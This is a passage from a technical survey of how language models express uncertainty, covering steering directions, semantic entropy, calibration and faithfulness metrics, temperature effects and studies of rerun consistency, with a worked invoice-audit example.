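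They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and three sets of short factual questions. A prompt asked each model to hedge if it was uncertain. A larger Llama model scored the verbal uncertainty of the answers, and the researchers collected the questions with the highest and lowest scores. A model represents the text it has read so far as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each question, averaged them for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

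$$\hat{r} = \bar{h}_{\text{uncertain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{certain}}$$

Scaling $\hat{r}$ to length one gave a direction $r$ for each layer. From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions separated cleanly, and different question sets produced similar directions.

To test whether the direction affected wording, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha r$. In all three models, positive values of $\alpha$ made the answers sound less certain and negative values made them sound more certain. A direction found with one question set also worked on the other two. The direction's effect on wording is the best-tested causal step in this account.

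They compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups. When they asked for the famous piece in the opera *The Tsar Sultan*, all ten answers had different meanings, which gives an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. One answer correctly named "Flight of the Bumblebee", and another wrongly credited the opera to Verdi. High semantic entropy corresponds roughly to low intrinsic confidence.

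For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the uncertainty expressed in its wording and its semantic entropy was 0.59 on one question set, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on the third. The 0.05 exaggerates how separate the two measures are, because on that set the model replied "I don't know" all ten times to 31% of the questions. The wording of those replies is as uncertain as possible, but their semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71, so the two kinds of uncertainty are related but not the same.

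Ji and colleagues then steered answers that seemed likely to be wrong, steering more strongly where the wording was much more certain than the semantic entropy justified. The table shows percentages of all questions, averaged over the three question sets. Hedged errors are total errors minus confident errors, both measured after steering.

| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Hedged errors after | Correct answers, before → after | Refusals, before → after |
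|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell a good deal, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model only about a third of the drop came from errors that now carried a hedge. Most of the rest came from refusals. In Qwen, hedged errors accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop. These figures don't show whether a model kept the same wrong claim and just added a hedge, which we would need to know to compare them with the invoice reports.

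Some of the improvement also came simply from disturbing the activations. On one question set, confident errors in the smaller Llama model fell from 40.2% to 35.2% when the researchers added a random direction, and to 26.2% when they added the verbal-uncertainty direction. On another set, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with the random direction and to 19.0% with the verbal-uncertainty direction. The choice of direction clearly affects the error rate, but the size of the effect depends on the questions.

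Guo and colleagues found a similar separation when a model states its confidence as a number. Before their training, the model's internal activity led it to state high confidence whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, it gave low numbers for many wrong answers, though most of its internal representations changed little. They conclude that the model already had a signal about its reliability but had been expressing it badly.

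The random draw still determines whether a particular run hedges. Ji and colleagues measured their direction at the end of the question, before the answer began. Two runs of the same prompt have the same activations at that point, apart from rounding, so the direction doesn't explain why one hedges and the other doesn't.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines of this kind are defaults, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows users and developers to override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

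An instruction to express uncertainty leaves the wording open. The model could comply by writing "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice", "Invoice 4417 was probably paid twice", or a flat statement followed by a note about the missing invoice number. It is also unclear how much doubt the model should have before it uses any of these. Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's guidance vague because it ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the ranking holds whether silence is worth 0.1 or 0.9. The model should answer with an 11% chance of being right if silence is worth 0.1, but stay silent even with an 89% chance if silence is worth 0.9.

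Written guidance also has to work through training. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the Model Spec as a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. If the examples and rewards used to teach the guidance treat "I suspect" and "probably" as equally acceptable, the model will keep some probability of using each. It will also keep some probability of stating the claim as fact wherever a grader accepts that.

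## How is stated certainty scored?

Researchers can score how certain a claim sounds against either the truth or the model's own consistency. By the first standard, about 80% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence should be correct. By the second, a claim should sound about 80% certain if 80% of fresh runs would support it. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, if a clerk recorded a single payment of invoice 4417 twice, every run might report a double payment. "Invoice 4417 was paid twice" would then match the model's consistency perfectly but be false.

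### Agreement with the truth

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of claims in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

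The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in each claim and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination needs a different measure, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 if confidence separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

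Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 60 are true. The table compares three ways it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for 50 claims (45 true), 0.3 for the other 50 (15 true) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.09 and 0.03 for the same two groups | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The constant confidence of 0.6, an example from the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues, is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use it to decide which claims to check. The confidences in the bottom row are far too low, yet the AUROC is as good as in the row above because AUROC depends only on their order. The Brier score penalizes both faults but combines them in one number.

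A well-calibrated model can still be poor at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the simulation where a model lost 52% of its correct answers by abstaining, Yona and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC was 0.71. They found values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in published work on factual questions, and even at 0.85 the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and correct answers, since neither ECE nor AUROC shows what share of correct answers a model would lose to reach a particular error rate.

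The scores also depend on which confidence goes into these formulas. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calculates ECE and the Brier score from intrinsic confidence, so the wording of the answer has no effect. A model that never hedges could get the same ECE as one that hedges well. Scoring the wording itself requires first converting phrases like "I suspect" into numbers.

### Agreement with the model's own answers

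Yona and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, use decisiveness for this. They write it as a reader's probability for a claim $A$, given only the question $Q$ and the response $R$:

$$\text{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

For intrinsic confidence, they sample $k$ more answers with claims $A_1, \dots, A_k$:

$$\text{conf}_M(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

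The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two claims contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap over the $n$ claims in the response:

$$\text{faithfulness}_M(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \lvert \text{dec}(A; R, Q) - \text{conf}_M(A) \rvert$$

Needless hedges and missing hedges both lower the score. The score is an average across findings, so one badly worded finding has little effect on a long report's score. If 29 findings match perfectly and the thirtieth is off by 0.5, the report scores 0.98.

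In the 2024 paper, the formula for intrinsic confidence is correct, but the sentence introducing it mistakenly describes confidence as the fraction of sampled claims that contradict $A$. Liu and Cohan make the same mistake. If $A$ is that the company paid twice, and 16 of 20 fresh runs match it while the other four have the company paying once, the formula gives 0.8, but the sentence would give 0.2. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues describes confidence correctly.

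Readers care about whether a claim is true, but Yona and colleagues argue for scoring a model's stated certainty against its own intrinsic confidence, because calibration against the truth is too much to require. A model that can't tell its correct claims from its wrong ones could become calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which would make the hedges useless. Intrinsic confidence, they say, is always available to the model in principle. They also imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums and repeats it every time. A calibrated hedge would misrepresent this model by making it sound doubtful about something on which its answers never vary. The feasibility argument is the stronger of the two. The thought experiment seems weak from the reader's side, because someone about to demand a refund from a supplier would much prefer the calibrated hedge, if the model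 could produce it.

### How judge models apply the formulas

Scoring thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so researchers use another language model, called a judge. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra. One prompt, which includes worked examples, has it extract the claim from an answer and rate how decisively the claim is stated. An answer that begins "I think" and names an episode of a television series gets 0.8. If an answer gives the episode as either the first or the second, the claim that it was the first gets 0.5. They used another prompt to check whether two answers contradict each other. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

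Under the contradiction test's prompt, an answer that avoids the question contradicts nothing. If ten fresh runs say that the company paid twice and ten decline to answer, intrinsic confidence is therefore 1. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues instead check whether each fresh answer supports the claim, and count a verdict of "not applicable" as half a contradiction, which would give 0.75. The difference could matter a good deal for audit reports, where a second run may leave out invoice 4417. Neither rule distinguishes an omission caused by doubt from one caused by lack of space.

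Decisiveness is harder to judge than contradiction. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash with ratings by people. The correlation was 0.88 for short factual answers containing a stock hedge, but only 0.63 for longer texts. A finding in an audit report probably falls between the two.

The quantity being scored has also changed. Gani and colleagues' prompt calls for a rating of how assertive a statement is, whereas the original definition was how likely a reader would think it is. The two ratings can differ. For example, "The odds are exactly even" is an assertive sentence about a claim that a reader would put at 0.5. The examples in the prompt mix both kinds of rating. One sentence with "probably" gets 0.689, while another, about processes that "are likely to play key roles" in evolution,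 gets 0.267. Few readers would take "likely" to mean a chance of about one in four.

### What run-to-run spread does to the scores

Suppose the judge makes no errors and the intrinsic confidence in the double payment is 0.8. Of the runs that report it, 60% write "Invoice 4417 was paid twice", with a decisiveness of 1.0, and 40% write "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice", with a decisiveness of 0.5. The mean decisiveness is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the intrinsic confidence.

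The flat version's stated certainty is 0.2 too high, which gives a faithfulness of 0.8. The hedged version's is 0.3 too low, which gives 0.7. The expected faithfulness is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76.

A small piece of algebra separates the two things that can go wrong. Write $d$ for the decisiveness of a run, $c$ for the intrinsic confidence and $\mu$ for the mean decisiveness $\mathbb{E}\,d$. Then

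$$(d-c)^2 = (d-\mu)^2 + 2(d-\mu)(\mu-c) + (\mu-c)^2$$

Now average over runs. The middle term vanishes, because $\mu - c$ is the same in every run and $d - \mu$ averages to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}(d-c)^2 = (\mathbb{E}\,d-c)^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

The squared gap is therefore the squared error of the average wording plus the run-to-run spread. For the invoice, the average wording has no error, so the whole squared gap is run-to-run spread, which is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

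If the model always stated the claim as fact, its squared gap would fall to 0.04 and its faithfulness would rise to 0.8, even though it would sound too certain every time. With only these two wordings available, overconfidence scores better than a mixture that is right on average. Always writing "very probably" would score a perfect 1 for faithfulness if readers took it to mean 0.8.

Ordinary faithfulness uses the absolute gap, which doesn't divide up in this way. Suppose the intrinsic confidence were only 0.4. Both wordings would then be too strong, and the expected absolute gap would be 0.4, the distance from the intrinsic confidence to the mean decisiveness of 0.8. A model that always sounded 0.8 certain would get the same score, so the spread would add nothing to the absolute gap. It would still add 0.06 to the expected squared gap, on top of 0.16 for the average wording. *Reinforcement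 Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared gap as a training reward for numerical confidence, so the identity applies directly to that reward.

Measurement also adds error. With 20 fresh runs, an intrinsic confidence of 0.8 will often come out as 0.7 or 0.9, and a perfectly worded claim would average a faithfulness of about 0.93. The same noise adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008 to the expected squared gap. The judge's mistakes are probably a bigger problem. Gani and colleagues found that the judge's mean squared error against human ratings was 0.019 for short answers and 0.038 for longer texts, which is large beside a spread of 0.06. Some of that error will be the same for every use of a phrase and so won't look like spread, but the rest could, so it would help to have the judge rate identical sentences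 several times before measuring spread.

A test that scores one answer per question can't distinguish variation in wording between answers from an error in the average wording. The data needed to tell them apart may already exist. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers per question and extracted the claims with the same prompt that rates decisiveness. Their faithfulness score uses only the claims from those answers, but the ratings would show how much the wording varied.

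The same problem affects calibration. Suppose that 80% of claims like the one about invoice 4417 are true and that the model hedges at random, so hedged claims are true as often as flat ones. The 60% of claims stated flatly have a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.8. The 40% that are hedged have a confidence of 0.5 and the same accuracy. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. If researchers average stated confidence over runs before comparing it with the truth, every claim gets a confidence of 0.8 and the calibration error is 0.

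Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The error is 0.24 for someone who receives a single report, and zero for an average over many reports that nobody would read. The difference comes from the run-to-run spread, which again accounts for the 0.06 drop in the Brier score, from 0.22 per run to 0.16 after averaging. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Averaging corrects the calibration of these claims, but it can't show which of them are true if the hedges never depended on whether they were true.

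### Averaging faithfulness over a whole test

To compare models, researchers need a single score for each model across a set of questions. Averaging faithfulness is misleading because the result depends on how easy the questions are. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness equals its intrinsic confidence, so on easy questions where that confidence averages 0.9, it scores 0.9 without expressing any uncertainty.

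Yona and colleagues therefore proposed conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which gives every level of confidence equal weight:

$$\text{cMFG} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim U[0,1]}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{faithfulness} \mid \text{conf}_M = v\big]\Big]$$

In practice, they sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten results. A model that always answers decisively now scores 0.5, because its faithfulness equals $v$, which averages 0.5 across the bins.

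They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence. That is true of constant decisiveness at 1.0, but not of constant decisiveness in general. For a fixed level $a$, the score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 \lvert a - v \rvert \, dv = 1 - \frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2}{2}$$

At $a = 1$ this is 0.5, and at $a = 0.5$ it is 0.75. A model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer would score much higher than one that never hedged, even though its stated certainty would be just as uninformative.

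| Decisiveness of each answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 for 60% of answers and 0.5 for 40%, by chance | 0.60 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, uniformly at random | 0.67 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always half the intrinsic confidence | 0.75 |
| Equal to the intrinsic confidence | 1.00 |

The invoice pattern of 60% flat statements and 40% hedges, applied regardless of confidence, would score 0.60. Wording set at half the intrinsic confidence tracks it perfectly but always understates it, and scores no higher than wording held at a constant 0.5. Any score between 0.5 and 0.75 could therefore come from hedges unrelated to confidence, and that range includes the 2024 paper's best result, 0.70.

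The 2024 paper also gives a baseline of 0.5 for a random level of decisiveness, which is correct if the level is a coin toss between 0 and 1 but not if it is uniformly random. Later papers have tended to repeat the baseline. In 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that a score of 0.5 corresponds to decisiveness that is independent of confidence, and Liu and colleagues wrote the same of "random or constant" confidence. Neither group mentions that a constant hedge can reach 0.75.

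A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a useful second measure, and Liu and colleagues report one in *MetaFaith*. It would be 1 for the model whose decisiveness is always half its confidence and about 0 for one that hedges at random. It is undefined when decisiveness is constant, which is at least a warning. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence in 2024 and described the relationship as weak, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the baseline.

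Researchers have fixed two other faults. Liu and colleagues and Gani and colleagues, whose author lists overlap, point out that many models never have a low intrinsic confidence on a given test, which leaves some of the ten bins empty. If a model's confidence runs only from 0.6 to 1.0 and its wording matches perfectly, four bins score 1. Filling the other six with 0.5 brings the total down to 0.7. Their revised score, cMFG\*, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and weights each bin's average faithfulness $\hat f_j$ by the width $w_j$ of the confidence range it covers:

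$$\text{cMFG}^* = \frac{\sum_j w_j \hat f_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The perfectly worded model now correctly scores 1, but the revision makes the baseline problem worse. When confidence ranges from 0.6 to 1.0, a model that never hedges scores 0.8, and one that always sounds 0.8 certain scores 0.9. A reader can't interpret a cMFG\* of 0.8 without knowing the range of confidence used to compute it. The choice of metric also matters in practice. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.54 with the old score and 0.70 with the new one.

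### The objection from temperature

All of these faithfulness scores depend on intrinsic confidence, which changes with the temperature. Keeling and Street see this as a reason not to treat intrinsic confidence as a measure of belief. If a model has degrees of belief, they are presumably encoded in its weights, which don't change when the user changes the temperature.

The invoice example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that at temperature 1, a token decides between "twice" and "once", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and another decides between the flat and the hedged wording, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The table applies the softmax formula to both choices.

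| Setting | Intrinsic confidence | Mean decisiveness | Expected faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, in theory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

If every answer is decoded greedily, the model gets a perfect faithfulness score because it always gives the same answer and always sounds sure of it, even though it handles the payment records no better. In 2024, Yona and colleagues avoided this result by scoring a greedy answer against sampled ones, but this method still requires choosing a temperature for the sampled answers.

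Keeling and Street's remedy is to sample at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off. The choice has some basis, because developers typically train models at that temperature. It deals with the distortion but doesn't settle their doubt about whether the frequencies reflect credences at all.

The best reply is to treat intrinsic confidence only as a prediction of the model's behaviour and drop the claim that it measures belief. An intrinsic confidence of 0.8, measured at a temperature of 1, predicts that about 16 of the next 20 runs with the same prompt and settings will not contradict the claim being scored. Anyone can test that prediction, whether or not the model has degrees of belief. Under the meaning that Yona and colleagues propose, a hedge is the same kind of prediction. Some services fix the temperature at 1, as Amazon's does for Claude Fable 5, so a confidence measured at that temperature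 applies to the only setting their users can get.

The reply works, but the 2026 paper also says that faithful uncertainty depends only on the model's internal states, and the table shows that it depends on the temperature too. A hedge that is faithful at a temperature of 1 may express too much doubt at 0.5. Published scores should therefore come with their sampling settings, which vary. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues report a temperature of 1 but say that they used beam search with 20 beams to get the answers for estimating confidence. Beam search normally looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing texts at random, so if each text it finds counts equally, the share of them that agree may not match the share of fresh runs that would agree. In the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, most models ran at a temperature of 1, while the Qwen3 models ran with their developer's recommended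 settings.

Reading confidence directly from a model's probabilities would avoid resampling, but Keeling and Street see a different obstacle, which is that the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than claims, and several tokens can affirm the same claim. Adding the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" helps, but hedges are harder to include. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief, because "probably" already expresses partial belief.

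Gani and colleagues estimated models' confidence in three ways from the reasoning they write out before answering. The first estimate used token probabilities along with the model's hidden states, the second used how sharply the probabilities favoured a few tokens, and the third used agreement among resampled continuations. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.82 by the first estimate, 0.61 by the second and 0.70 by the third. The average decisiveness of the same reasoning was 0.55, so the model sounded much too hesitant by the first estimate but only slightly too hesitant by the second. The second estimate also depends on a choice as arbitrary as that of a temperature. The researchers divided the raw value by 8 to get a number between 0 and 1, and they picked 8 after looking at the range in early experiments.

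## How far does stated certainty move when the answer stays the same?

In the invoice example, decisiveness falls from 1.0 to 0.5 whenever the model writes "I suspect", but those figures are invented. Researchers have run three kinds of test that help show how much real models vary in the certainty they state. In the first, they rerun the same prompt and compare the answers. In the second, they reword a claim without changing its meaning, for instance from "invoice 4417 was paid twice" to "the company paid invoice 4417 two times", and measure the model's confidence in each version. In the third, they keep the claim the same and change how they ask for the model's confidence.

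Only rerunning an identical prompt isolates the effect of random sampling. When researchers reword the claim or the request, the different text can change the model's probabilities before any sampling takes place.

### Rerunning the same prompt

A simple, direct experiment would be to ask a model many questions several times each, group the answers to each question by the claim they make, rate how decisive each answer sounds, and measure how much the ratings vary within each group. No published study appears to have done this for hedges. Liu and Cohan average over all sentences that share a marker, such as "perhaps", regardless of what the sentences claim, so their averages can't show whether a model keeps the same marker when it repeats a claim.

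The experiment wouldn't need many runs per question. If two answers make the same claim with decisiveness $d_1$ and $d_2$, then $(d_1-d_2)^2/2$ equals the run-to-run spread on average. In the invoice example, 48% of pairs differ by 0.5, which gives a spread of $0.48 \times 0.5^2/2 = 0.06$. With one matching pair for each of 1,000 similar questions, the standard error would be about 0.002. The judge model's inconsistency would still need a separate check.

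The closest evidence from repeated runs concerns confidence stated as a percentage. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 yes/no questions from facts in the Wikidata database and had models state their confidence in each answer. They put the whole set to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o six times, including four times in December 2024 and a final time in February 2025. They kept the prompts the same but changed the order of the questions. GPT-3.5's mean confidence was 0.94 in all six rounds, and GPT-4o's was 0.93 or 0.94.

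The mean was steady, and confidence on individual questions also changed little between rounds. The standard deviation of that change was about 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. Because the change includes noise from two rounds, the noise in one answer is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or roughly 0.03 for GPT-3.5. By comparison, the standard deviation in the invoice example is 0.245.

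However, GPT-3.5's stated confidence varied little from question to question, with a standard deviation of only 0.045 across all 10,000 questions. Rerun noise accounted for nearly 40% of the variance in its percentages, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o in the December rounds. Someone who trusted a 96% claim from GPT-3.5 more than a 92% one would have been relying quite heavily on chance.

Sun and colleagues did not group the rounds by answer, and some answers changed between rounds. They report that under 2% changed per repetition, but their table of differences implies 5% to 7% for GPT-3.5, because when an answer can only switch between right and wrong, the variance of the change nearly equals the share that switched. Those switches probably don't explain the movement in confidence, since confidence would have to jump by about 17 points at each switch, and GPT-3.5's percentages were seldom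 far from 94. GPT-3.5 also kept the same answer through all six rounds on 87.6% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so on 92.3%. Recalculating the spread on those questions alone would show how much confidence moves when the answer stays the same, at least for confidence stated as a percentage.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also reports average stated confidence, for a forecasting model run at different temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, agreement between runs fell from 66% to 30%, and the mean number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Mean stated confidence, however, stayed near 50% until a temperature of about 1.6, beyond which the model began to produce malformed answers. This is not surprising, because temperature acts on the logits after the model has computed them, and the model has no obvious way to allow for it unless the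 prompt mentions it. Again, a flat average doesn't show that confidence in any particular claim was steady.

One experiment kept the claim fixed and expressed confidence in words. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. They hid the label and had models guess it. In repeated runs at a temperature of 1, the results for each sentence were "largely consistent", but the researchers give no figure. The models were also choosing the scientists' confidence from four labels, which is a narrower task than deciding whether to hedge a finding of their own. Consistent answers were not necessarily accurate. Without a search tool, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose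 the scientists' label 48.7% of the time.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They scored consistency by whether a chatbot gave "materially the same answer" over time and across different phrasings, and scored the communication of uncertainty separately, under transparency. A chatbot that stated a claim as fact on Sunday and hedged it on Monday could therefore get full marks for consistency. Asking a question daily also differs from simply rerunning it, because the news changes and companies update their products.

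TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, gives an example of answers that changed. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly said 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots sounded equally confident whether their answers were right or out of date. If he is right, their tone varied less than their answers, the opposite of what happened in the two invoice reports. But this is his impression, and Full Fact's consistency score can't confirm it.

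Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured changes in the answer itself. They had ChatGPT judge 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers true or false, ten times each with an identical prompt. GPT-3.5 was right all ten times for 66.3% of the hypotheses in 2024, and GPT-5 mini for 72.9% in 2025. The answer changed between runs for 19.8% of the hypotheses in 2024 and 13.2% in 2025. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that over a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but that figure includes the 13.9% that each model got wrong all ten times. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek recalls several hypotheses that split five to five.

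Flips like these are the reason to group answers by claim. If a model says "true" with 90% confidence and then "false" with 60% confidence, the 30-point drop doesn't measure how its certainty about one claim varies. Newer models still flip, even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get such questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%.

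### Rewording the answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-4o to group the answers by meaning. They then compared ten ways of assigning a confidence score to an answer, using eleven models and four sets of factual questions. They did not measure hedges, but one of the ten methods was to prompt the model to state how certain it was.

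Their stability score measures how much confidence varies inside $G_i$, the largest group of equivalent answers to question $i$:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}\{c(y) : y \in G_i\}$$

Here $c(y)$ is the confidence score for answer $y$, and $N$ is the number of questions. If the invoice wordings had confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their stability would be 1 − 0.245, or about 0.76.

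A method could get perfect stability by giving every answer the same score, so they added a test of whether confidence changes when the meaning does. Let $S_i$ be the smallest group of equivalent answers, and let $\Delta$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between the members of two groups. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \Delta(G_i, S_i) - \Delta(G_i, G_i) \rvert$$

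The table shows results for two of the question sets, SciQ (science) and PopQA (often obscure facts), averaged over the models. The last row comes from a simulation in which confidence was randomly 0 or 1, with 1 more likely on easier questions.

| Confidence score | Stability (SciQ, PopQA) | Sensitivity (SciQ, PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty the model states | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
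| Probability of "True" when the model checks the answer | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Classifier that sees only the question | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Simulated random confidence | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Stated certainty hardly changed whether the model reworded its answer or gave a different one, much like the classifier that never sees the answer. The other two scores responded more to a change of meaning. However, random confidence also reached a sensitivity of 0.18 in the simulation, so high sensitivity is meaningful only when stability is also high.

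The near-perfect stability may also be overstated. If all ten answers to a question differ, the largest group has one member and a standard deviation of zero, so the formula counts the question as perfectly stable. The instructions also asked for the answer alone, with no explanation, so many answers in a group were probably the same few words. That makes it a mild test of rewording, and the answer-only format left almost no room for a phrase like "I suspect".

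In a stricter test, Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) filled in the answer where the model would normally put its guess and let the model add only the probability that the answer was correct. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using greedy decoding so that there was no random draw. For questions from the quiz set TriviaQA, they supplied two accepted forms of the correct answer. The models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence on average than the alternative. When the two forms were different strings, the gap was 0.152.

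Whether the answer was correct mattered less. Across the question sets, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one taken from another model. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the correct one less in 22%. They did give low confidence to irrelevant answers, averaging 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question.

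These results seem to contradict the near-perfect stability that Xia and colleagues found, but that study used answers sampled from the models themselves. Kim and Kang supplied an alternative form that matched the model's own correct answer only 18% of the time, compared with 77% for the standard form. When a model's own correct answer differed from the standard form, the two received almost the same confidence, with a gap of 0.005. So stated confidence may depend on how familiar the wording is to the model. This is mildly reassuring for the invoice reports, because the model wrote both sentences. But if an auditor paraphrases the finding and then asks the model how sure it is, the model may give a different number than it would have given for the original sentence.

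### Changing the request for confidence

When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence, its first-round averages were 0.94 for the answer, 0.96 for the facts behind it and 0.91 for the reasoning. Multiplying the facts and reasoning scores gave an average of 0.87, which is 0.07 below its stated confidence in the answer. That gap is about two and a half times the variation between reruns of the same model.

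They connect the lower product with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. But the two requests may have measured different things, because a model can answer a yes/no question correctly by luck even when its facts or reasoning are wrong. If it is lucky half the time, its chance of a correct answer is 0.87 + 0.13/2, or about 0.94, which is what GPT-3.5 stated. Its actual accuracy was 0.35, so the match does not make these numbers accurate.

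Rewording an instruction without changing its substance seems to have little effect on stated certainty. Xia and colleagues compared ten versions of the task prompt, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", using greedy decoding. On a scale like the one for stability, stated certainty scored 0.99 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA. Lacombe and colleagues also reworded their prompt and found the climate results largely unchanged.

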